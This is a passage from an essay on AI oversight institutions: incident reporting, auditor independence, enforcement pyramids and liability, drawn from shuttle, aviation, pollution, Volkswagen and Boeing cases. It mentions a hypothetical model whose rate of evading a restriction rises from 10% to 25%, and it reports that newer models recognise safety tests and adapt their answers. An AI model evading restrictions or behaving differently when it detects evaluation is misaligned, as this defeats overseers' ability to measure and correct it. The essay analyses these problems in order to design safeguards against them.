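The engineers attributed the 0.171 inches of damage to a ring that had never sealed. They concluded that the leak check had missed the fault because its pressure was too low, so they raised the pressure. The damage was in the joint between the booster and its nozzle, and Mulloy put a launch constraint on that joint but not on the joints between the booster's segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other as well. The joint that failed on Challenger was between segments. When a prediction fails, a good reopening rule would require a new review of every approval that relied on the same analysis.

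Old approvals also need to be reviewed again. By 2003, the shuttle program had granted waivers for 3,233 hazards that could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and more than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to let the finding lapse when an assumption no longer holds. A serious incident or a new release would also trigger a fresh review.

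An anomaly log is useful only if problems stay open until they are fixed. Thiokol engineer Brian Russell testified that in December 1985, NASA's engineering director at the Marshall center wanted to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Russell wrote a letter asking to close the O-ring problem, although he was on the team still trying to fix it. When the commission's chairman asked why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy testified that this was an error because he had rejected the request. But the tracking system no longer prompted reviewers to raise the problem, and Challenger flew without a signed waiver. Only someone who has checked the repair, and who gains nothing from a shorter list, should be able to close an entry.

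The Columbia board admired how the US Air Force checked its rockets. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, reviewed each rocket from its design requirements through to an evaluation after the flight. It had its own laboratories and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for the rockets Aerospace checked, against 14.6% for commercial ones. The comparison is only suggestive, since the Air Force may also have chosen more reliable rockets or spent more on them, but it supports giving the whole series of results to people who can do their own analysis.

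### Aviation's confidential reporting system

Even when a company records anomalies well, other companies may not learn of the danger. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

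The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has operated since April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew or anyone else can report a hazard or a mistake. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who file them. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the people involved before sharing what they have learned.

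The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what a reporter gets in return. The agency promises not to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone, apart from those about crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation in another way, it may still find the pilot at fault, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified
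- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

NASA returns a time-stamped strip from the form, which the pilot can use to prove that they filed a report. It sends reports about accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, and reports about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA. It leaves the names on both kinds of report.

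Under these conditions, a pilot who misread an instruction can report it at little risk, but one who deliberately broke a rule to save time gets no protection from the penalty. The system also helps reveal normalized risk, because an analyst who reads similar reports from several airlines may recognise a pattern in what each airline had treated as an isolated event.

NASA says the number of accidents prevented by its aviation safety reporting system is "unknowable". By April 2026, it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It credits the system with contributing to several safety measures, including the 1981 rule that bars crews from unnecessary activity at critical points in a flight.

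Even the number of ASRS reports is hard to interpret. NASA called the 2023 rise a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. More reports could also mean more mistakes, or more pilots who want the waiver, which AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* gives as a frequent reason for filing. NASA says the reports cannot measure how often something happens or establish a stable trend, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes. Like the temperature comparison on the eve of the Challenger launch, the reports leave out the uneventful flights.

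### Incident reports and risk reports on AI in 2026

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted way of collecting reports of near misses for AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. Using public information on 24 countries, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) judged that only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses at the end of August 2026.

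The table compares aviation's reports with the main kinds of published or official information about AI risks.

| Kind of report | Who supplies it | Does it cover events without harm? | Can it show a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety reports | Individuals, to NASA | Yes | No |
| AI incident reports required by law | Developers and providers, to officials | Seldom, though California and New York include some | Not by themselves |
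| Public AI incident databases | Mainly the press and the public | Some do | No |
| Companies' own risk reports | The developer | If it chooses to | Yes, if it publishes the number of tests |

Public incident databases depend on someone outside the company noticing a problem, so they will rarely contain a strange test result that staff explained away. They also record harms better than causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* compared four such databases and found that none required an explanation of how an AI agent had failed.

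A company's risk report is the better place to look for drift, because it can cover harmless anomalies and compare a model with all its predecessors. But the company chooses which evidence and comparisons to include, and a report that compares each model only with the previous one would hide the drift from 10% to 25%. Outsiders can challenge a weak argument, as METR did in May 2026, but they cannot chart scores that the company leaves out or redacts.

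Copying the aviation system would take more than a reporting form. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that the companies, the regulator and the investigators must be separate bodies, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. AI staff who report would also need some protection from punishment, although such immunity can conflict with liability. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites European aviation law as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment of the reporter.

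Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a description of an unusual test could identify both the company and the team. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing the written account with categories broad enough that each contains many reports. That would protect people better but remove the details an analyst needs to recognise a new kind of failure.

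### When more reports hide the important one

Suppose a developer's staff file 1,000 reports a month, ten of them about serious problems, and reviewers have time to investigate 200. If the reviewers choose at random, they find two of the ten on average. If the company then broadens its reporting requirement and staff file 5,000 reports, 20 of them serious, the same reviewers find fewer than one on average. If a quick first reading could place half of the serious reports among the 200 they investigate, they would find ten.

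Sorting reports can matter more than the number received. In February 2026, NASA's aviation analysts received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. AI developers can automate some of the sorting, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitors produce many alerts that people must check. Companies also need reports from people. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

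NASA's shuttle reviewers were overloaded too. Vaughan found that when rules sent documents to more people, more documents went unread, while summaries left things out. Any method of reducing structural secrecy has to avoid making these problems worse.

### Stone's proposals

Vaughan took several such methods from Christopher Stone's *Where the Law Ends* (1975). In her summary, Stone wanted the law to focus more on how a company makes decisions than on what it decides. The law could require a company to change who receives which information, who has authority over a decision, and who sits on the board.

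One of Stone's tools was the consent decree, a settlement between a company and the government that a court can enforce. The company would have to "mend the information net", for example by setting up detailed internal reports. An AI developer might have to send certain test results straight to its directors, without letting the release team rewrite them. Of Stone's proposals, this one carries the greatest risk of hiding important information among routine reports, because requiring another report is easier than getting anyone to read it. It would work best if the decree required something narrow, such as a single chart comparing every model's score with the original limit, and banned shortening it.

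Stone also proposed putting public directors on company boards to represent the public. They could ask questions an employee might not dare to ask. But directors are at the top of the hierarchy, and the Columbia board described how reports become "rolled-up" as they rise, until weak signals disappear. A public director who reads the same one-page summary as everyone else will probably reach the same conclusion. The position would be much more useful with a small staff and the right to read any original log.

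The third of these proposals is a resident inspector, who works inside the company on the government's behalf. An inspector depends less on written reports and can follow up an odd remark or ask to see the raw result behind a summary. This adds no paperwork, but a few inspectors can watch only a small part of a large developer, so they need a trend chart to decide where to look. Vaughan adds that frequent visits may lead some employees to hide misconduct more carefully.

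### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

Stone also wanted the law to help whistleblowers, employees who report a danger or a violation outside the usual chain of command. Such laws typically forbid employers to fire or punish whistleblowers for reporting, let them sue if that happens, and name an official who can receive the report. They may also override confidentiality agreements. These protections make speaking up less risky for employees and let warnings bypass managers who would have softened them.

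Bob Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, might have used such a route. In October 1985, he began a report on the O-ring team's delays with the word "HELP!", and by December he was telling colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the problem. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

A warning is less likely to get lost among whistleblowers' reports than among routine ones, because few people blow the whistle without a strong reason. That also makes whistleblowers a poor source of early warnings about a normalized risk, because in a team that has come to accept the risk, perhaps nobody believes that anything is wrong. A law that protects only reports of illegal conduct also would not protect someone who reported a slow rise in a test score that broke no rule. Vaughan found that the one engineer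 who feared a catastrophe on the eve of the Challenger launch said nothing during the conference because he followed NASA's norms about who could speak, so protection from dismissal might not have led him to speak up.

Auditors can interview staff without waiting for someone to complain, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose already include such interviews. An interviewer can ask a tester which result was most surprising, or which alarm people have stopped investigating, and the tester can answer without accusing anyone. A few well-chosen interviews also produce far less to read than a new reporting duty would.

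A direct question can bring out an employee's concerns, as it did in Ebeling's testimony. A member of the commission asked whether he had grown more worried as his colleagues accepted heat damage to the O-rings, modelled it, and then accepted a little more. Ebeling said he was sorry to be asked, then said yes. But he was speaking after seven people had died, and an employee whose company is about to release a product may be less frank. Vaughan also cautions that people often cannot describe the pressures that shaped their decisions, because they had stopped noticing those pressures. An interviewer with the company's own test results, going back to the first model, could ask about a change that the staff had never seen as a whole.

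## Why outside review does little against a company that conceals

A reviewer who interviews staff can use the results of every model since the first to show them a change they had missed. This requires the company to hand over all the results. A team that has come to see a risk as normal has no reason to withhold any, but managers who know the results look bad do, and they control most of what a reviewer relies on.

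Suppose a company's testers find that a new model evades a restriction in 25% of runs, and the managers expect an honest reviewer to object. They could supply an earlier version of the model, or only the logs of short tasks, on which it behaves well. They could grant access too late for difficult tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers already get far less time with models before release, though it attributes this to the pace of development and the cost of computing, not concealment. The managers could also pick a reviewer known for asking narrow questions. If the report were still unfavourable, they could release the model anyway, because outside reviewers have no power to stop them.

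A longer review helps, but Brundage and colleagues expect that even their months-long level 2 audit could miss a training run the company never mentioned.

### When concealment pays

Suppose an honest answer to the reviewer would stop the early release in the earlier example, which is worth $400 million to the company. If the managers care only about money, they will conceal the problem when

*gain from the release > chance of exposure × penalty for deceiving the reviewer*

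| Chance of exposure | Penalty needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 1% | over $40 billion |
| 5% | over $8 billion |
| 20% | over $2 billion |
| 50% | over $800 million |

The company in the example has $20 billion, so if the chance of exposure is 2% or less, no fine it could pay will deter it. Raising the chance of exposure from 5% to 50% has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by ten, even if the company couldn't pay the larger penalty.

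Becker's formula applies again, but the penalty is for the deception. The company can owe it even if the model never hurts anyone, so nobody has to wait for a catastrophe or estimate how likely one was. Managers who are honestly wrong about the risk owe nothing, because they told the reviewer what they believed.

The formula assumes that the company keeps its $400 million even if someone exposes it later. If exposure always came before the release, the company would lose the gain as well. The penalty needed would then fall to $400 million with a 50% chance of exposure, but only to $7.6 billion with a 5% chance.

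When concealment is exposed, prosecutors also have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A company that withheld a file can say it forgot the file or thought it irrelevant, and after a hurried release that may be true. If prosecutors could prove deception in only half the cases that came to light, the $8 billion in the table would become $16 billion.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on lenient reviewers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, many of its most polluting plants have had to file a yearly audit of their emissions with the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A typical plant paid about $480, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

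Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They took all 473 plants in two regions that appeared to need this kind of audit and chose about half at random for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
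- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 for each audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors.

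Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, while the repeat readings fell in that range for only 19%. A reading slightly under the limit kept a plant out of trouble and was less conspicuous than a very low one.

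Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, mostly because of a reduction in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

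The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants also had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. It took one of these steps in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

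Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but no group received the other reforms without the bonus. They think a higher fee would have achieved little without the repeat readings, since auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent numbers. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

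Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits a plant, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

This is strong evidence that changing who hires, pays and checks an auditor can make audits more honest, but weaker evidence about a company that deceives an honest auditor. Auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters properly just for the visit. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

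### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen prepared its cars specifically for the regulators' test. American regulators measured a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory, through a published sequence of speeds. In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers realised that they could not build a diesel engine that would meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and still appeal to customers. They wrote software that recognised the test and fully applied the emission controls only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

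A regulator could have repeated the official test any number of times without learning this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen had exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit. The group had hoped to show that diesels could be clean under strict American rules, not to expose a fraud.

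Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall, which did not bring the cars within the limit. The company confessed in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its diesels for the next year. By then it had sold more than half a million of the cars in the United States. Outside review eventually worked, once someone used a test the company had not prepared for and a regulator could block sales until it got an explanation.

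Most of this looks calculated. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, some engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught. Staff later refined the software to recognise tests more reliably, and employees deleted thousands of documents as the investigation advanced. By 2020, the company estimated that the scandal had cost it more than €31 billion. Managers who had foreseen that sum but put the chance of exposure at 5% would have expected a cost of about €1.6 billion, spread over many years of sales.

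So many people may have gone along with it for so long because it had come to seem normal. Many manufacturers' diesels in Europe polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and European regulators had largely tolerated the gap. An engineer who had spent years tuning cars for the test might have seen the software as a stronger version of a familiar practice. Some of those involved could have known it was illegal and still thought it ordinary, like the executives in the electrical-equipment conspiracy. That could not excuse the supervisor, who had to know there was something to catch.

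### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a harder case, because the regulator had handed part of the review to the manufacturer. The FAA has to approve a new aircraft, but it lets employees whom Boeing pays and manages check many of the details on its behalf. According to a September 2020 report by the House transportation committee, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit. In a company survey during the aircraft's certification, 39% of respondents who did these checks said they had perceived undue pressure.

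Two Boeing airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor gave it a false reading. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Such a requirement would have cost Boeing well over $100 million on Southwest's order alone. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. Staff agreed to present it outside the company as an addition to an older system.

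In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX learned that MCAS could now operate at low speeds, which made it much more likely to affect normal flights. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed did not find out until after the first crash. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group, and it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022, so the evidence that the deception was calculated is clearer for the company than for him.

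In other parts of the case, Boeing seems to have normalized a risk. Its engineers assumed, in line with standard guidance, that a pilot would recognize and correct an MCAS failure within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged that the result would be catastrophic, but Boeing kept the assumption. The engineers may have hidden a result they knew was damning, or they may have treated it as one slow response, much as the shuttle engineers explained away each damaged O-ring.

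The FAA's conduct after the first crash fits normalization better than calculation. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, because it believed a warning to pilots would control the risk in the meantime. FAA officials had no sales to protect, although they may have wanted to avoid grounding an aircraft they had approved.

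Delegation therefore gave little protection against either failure. The employees who checked the aircraft for the FAA worked in a culture where the four-second assumption was already accepted, and they depended on the company that wanted to avoid simulator training.

### Who pays, chooses and checks AI evaluators

Frontier AI evaluation in 2026 resembles Gujarat's old system in some ways, although far less money passes from companies to evaluators.

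| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The plant | A random draw | Usually the developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Donors or the developer |
| Who repeats the measurements? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for one reading in five | No body has this as its regular job |
| Who gets the full findings? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer, and others as far as the agreement allows |

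According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on outside assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes also test models, though they too generally need the companies' cooperation. The federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

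Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a second team under the same management gets 1. A separate organization paid by the company gets 2, which they say describes most outside audits of algorithms today. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays it, and it has an enforceable right of access.

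The evidence gets its own grade, based on who could have altered it without anyone noticing. The overall grade is the lowest of the individual grades, so even a fully independent auditor gets a low grade when working from logs the company can edit. A third grade covers auditors that use AI. If an evaluator examines a company's records with a model from the same family as the one under review, both models may miss the same fault. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss the same 4% of faults, but if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, that overlap rises to 12%.

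Refusing a company's money, as METR does for its risk assessments, does not make an evaluator fully independent. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. An evaluator could give in without writing anything false, by leaving out a test likely to cause a dispute with the company.

Donors may have interests too. AVERI, the institute behind the auditing proposal, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Its funders included the AI Underwriting Company, which has its own certification scheme for AI agents, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). A central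 pool of money would not settle that dispute, because somebody would still have to decide which evaluators qualified for funding.

Publication rights matter most when a company has something to hide. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as to the plant. When an AI developer redacts an evaluator's report, outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. As a partial solution, METR has read an unredacted document and said publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable. This works if readers trust METR and the original document is complete.

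Nobody regularly checks the evaluators. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings. If that reliably exposed one deception in five, the penalty needed in the $400 million example would fall from $8 billion to $2 billion. But repeating a test would expose only false results and careless testing, not a model the company had never mentioned to either evaluator.

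OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognise a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). This weakens any reviewer's evidence about how the models behave in ordinary use.

### Remedies for conflicts of interest, and their critics

Brundage and colleagues borrow many of their safeguards from financial auditing. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. Audit firms would disclose their financial ties and keep auditing separate from consulting. Their fees could not depend on the audit's result, and standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

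An audit firm should also avoid depending heavily on one client. Other industries often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but that would be hard to meet in AI because there are few frontier developers. A firm with five of them as clients, all paying equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each and need other work to stay under either limit.

The proposal calls for a body to check the auditors, like the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from audit firms that did poor work.

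Some of the proposal's safeguards target concealment. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it could not see, as financial auditors may do. The company then gains much less by refusing openly, but it can still benefit from hiding something the auditor doesn't know exists. For the highest assurance levels, the proposal adds random samples of logs and rewards for whistleblowers, which both make exposure more likely.

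Critics think a company should not choose or pay its auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument against a related plan for the state to license private verification organizations that compete to certify developers. If developers select and pay them, competition could reward the most lenient one, as it did in Gujarat. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money if the assessment was wrong.

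Brundage and colleagues agree with much of this criticism. They say that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and they suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry could pay instead. But they consider the evidence too thin to recommend any one of these. They require payment from someone other than the company only at the two highest assurance levels, which are not yet achievable. The critics are right that this leaves the main conflict of interest in place for the audits companies could have now.

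Insurance would not entirely remove the problem either. Suppose an insurer covers the first $1 billion of damage from a model with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The insurer's expected loss is at most $10 million, compared with $1 billion for society, so it has little reason to pay for a thorough audit that costs several million dollars a year. Insurers also compete for customers, and developers could choose one that asks fewer questions.

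Random assignment from a central fund has better evidence behind it, but that evidence comes from Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms measured standard pollutants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating frontier AI for safety, and many specialise in one kind of danger, so a random draw might have only two or three qualified candidates. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. For AI, that would mean drawing an evaluator at random every few years and having a different one repeat some of the tests in between.

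Other critics doubt that better auditors would be enough. Desai (2026), writing in *Schellman CEO* about the White House's recent agreement with AI companies, points out that a favourable report with a narrow scope can look like a general endorsement. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in demanding high standards for them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. A favourable report on a company that conceals could be worse than no report, because customers and officials would stop looking for problems.

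The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations depend on rules requiring someone to act on alarming results, and that no such rules exist. Volkswagen denied the findings from West Virginia for more than a year and stopped denying them only when it could not sell its new cars. If a developer received an equally damaging report from an evaluator with no power over the release, it could go ahead with the release without hiding the report.

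## How the two remedies support and obstruct each other

An evaluator's damaging report achieves little unless somebody with power over the company acts on it. But a regulator who is ready to act seldom knows why the company took the risk, because managers who had stopped noticing a danger and managers who decided the risk was worth taking will both say they thought the model was safe. Fining managers who made an honest mistake may make them less open with inspectors, while those who took the risk deliberately can ignore advice and release the model anyway.

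### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, offer the best-known solution, the enforcement pyramid. The regulator doesn't guess at the company's motive. It starts gently and lets the company's response decide the next step. In their main example, the regulator

1. tries to persuade the company to comply
2. sends a warning letter
3. imposes a civil fine
4. prosecutes
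5. suspends the company's licence
6. withdraws the licence for good.

The scheme is a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base. The regulator moves up a level only if the company refuses to cooperate, and becomes lenient again once the company cooperates.

Persuasion comes first partly because it takes less time and effort than prosecution. A mining inspectorate that always prosecutes will spend more time in court than in mines. Braithwaite also saw, during nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States, that managers often agreed to costly improvements although they faced almost no risk of a penalty. Such managers resent being treated as cheats, but other people exploit an inspector who never punishes anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate from American price control during the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade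 it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the evaders was credible.

A regulator needs intermediate sanctions because it can rarely use a drastic one. If it can only take a television station off the air, the station knows it will get away with most violations. Escalation also discourages companies from dragging out negotiations, because stalling leads to harsher sanctions.

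The pyramid suits a normalized risk better than an immediate fine. At the invented developer whose evasion rate crept from 10% to 25%, the regulator would begin by showing managers the whole series and asking them to hold the next release. Their answer is evidence about their motive. Suppose half of such companies have not noticed the change and half are calculating, and that 80% of the first group agree to wait but only 30% of the second do. Then about 78% of the companies that refuse are calculating, so escalation falls mainly on companies that a penalty can influence. The rest sincerely disagree with the regulator, as NASA's engineers might have done.

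Evidence that the pyramid works is mostly observational. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies found a group of agencies, including a central bank that could take over other banks, that almost never used their enormous powers. But Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others.

### When a single failure could be catastrophic

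Baldwin and Black (2008) object in *Really Responsive Regulation* that when a risk is potentially catastrophic, a regulator may have to start near the top of the pyramid instead of climbing it step by step. They add that competition or an industry's culture often influences companies more than the regulator does. A regulator also can't respond to violations it never detects, which was a serious problem in the English sea fisheries they studied.

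The example of the $400 million release shows how much harm a regulator can risk by escalating gradually. Each early release adds a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm. If the regulator tries persuasion after the first release, sends a letter after the second and fines the company after the third, society has borne an expected loss of about $3 billion before the company pays anything. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails with a profit-maximizing company that the regulator will deal with only once. A release that could end in catastrophe comes close to that situation, because the regulator may not get a useful second chance to deal with the company.

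The solution is to delay the release while the regulator tries to persuade the developer. Ayres and Braithwaite count drug regulators among the agencies that can rely on persuasion, because a drug company cannot sell a new product until they approve it. An AI regulator with the same power could spend two months going through test results with a developer without exposing the public to the model.

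Stopping a release loses money needlessly if the regulator is wrong about the risk. Suppose a delay would lose the whole $400 million, and the true added risk is either 1 in 100 or negligible. Stopping the release is then worthwhile if there is more than a 40% chance that the risk is 1 in 100. For dangers of this size, the regulator should have the power to stop a release from the start of the process. Fines and prosecutions can still follow the pyramid.

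Long, friendly dealings also give a company time to win the regulator over. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation*, his online summary of the theory, that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless third parties take part. Published evaluations of AI models would help outsiders take part.

### Setting a safety standard when companies can also be sued

The pyramid is a way to enforce a rule. How strict the rule should be depends partly on whether companies also face lawsuits, and Shavell's joint model deals with this. In the model, society wants each company to choose the spending on safety, *x*, that minimizes

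*x + p(x) × h*

where *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of spending and *h* is the harm it would do. A company that faces only liability minimizes something smaller:

*x + p(x) × q × (h or the company's assets, whichever is less)*

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue after an accident. The regulator can require a minimum level of spending but cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it must set the same minimum for all.

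Shavell then considers a regulator that has information about the harm that the companies lack. In that case, a minimum standard can correct for companies that underestimate the risk. This underestimation is the closest his model comes to normalized risk.

An invented example with two companies shows how the remedies combine. Each company's chance of causing a disaster is 10% divided by its safety spending in millions of dollars, so spending $10 million leaves a 1% chance. Company A could do $1 billion of harm but thinks a disaster is only one twenty-fifth as likely as it really is. Company B could do $49 billion of harm and estimates the chance correctly. Both could pay for all the harm they might cause, but victims recover damages only 64% of the time.

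| Method | A spends | B spends | Average cost to society per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $10 million | $70 million | $80 million |
| Liability alone | $1.6 million | $56 million | $104 million |
| A $50 million standard alone | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Liability and a $10 million standard | $10 million | $56 million | $82 million |

The cost to society is the safety spending plus the expected harm. Combining the standard with liability costs society least because the standard protects the public from A's mistake, while the threat of lawsuits makes B spend more than the standard requires. Without liability, the regulator's best single standard would be $50 million, which is too strict for A and too lax for B. Shavell likewise finds that the best standard is usually lower when companies also face liability.

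The advantage disappears if liability is too weak. If B could pay only $9.8 billion, a fifth of the harm, lawsuits alone would lead it to spend about $25 million. The regulator would then do best to return to the $50 million standard, and liability would add nothing.

The example also assumes that the regulator understands the risk better than A does. If the regulator gets its information from A's staff, the standard it sets may repeat their mistake. Outside review can give the regulator a separate estimate of the risk.

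### What works against corporate crime

Research on corporate crime also supports combining measures. Schell-Busey and three other criminologists pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of legal changes, punishments, regulatory policies and mixtures of these. Of the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and the result varied with the type of study. Mixtures consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. The researchers think regular inspections may do a lot of good if they come with cooperation or education aimed at the whole industry.

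This is encouraging for anyone who wants both outside review and penalties, but it doesn't show which mix to choose. Schell-Busey and colleagues complain that researchers define corporate crime inconsistently. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in their review but high confidence in an earlier one by much of the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014). Neither grade applies to catastrophes, which are too rare for this kind of study.

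### How review and penalties help each other

A dated record of an evaluation that recommended a longer test could help victims prove negligence. It could also make the punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses more practical, because the awards don't need to be as large when victims are more likely to prove their case.

Managers may also first learn from an evaluation that the evasion rate has more than doubled. If they then release the model anyway, a court may find that they consciously disregarded the danger, which gives them a new reason to think about the penalty. Review can therefore make deterrence work on managers whom it could not have influenced before.

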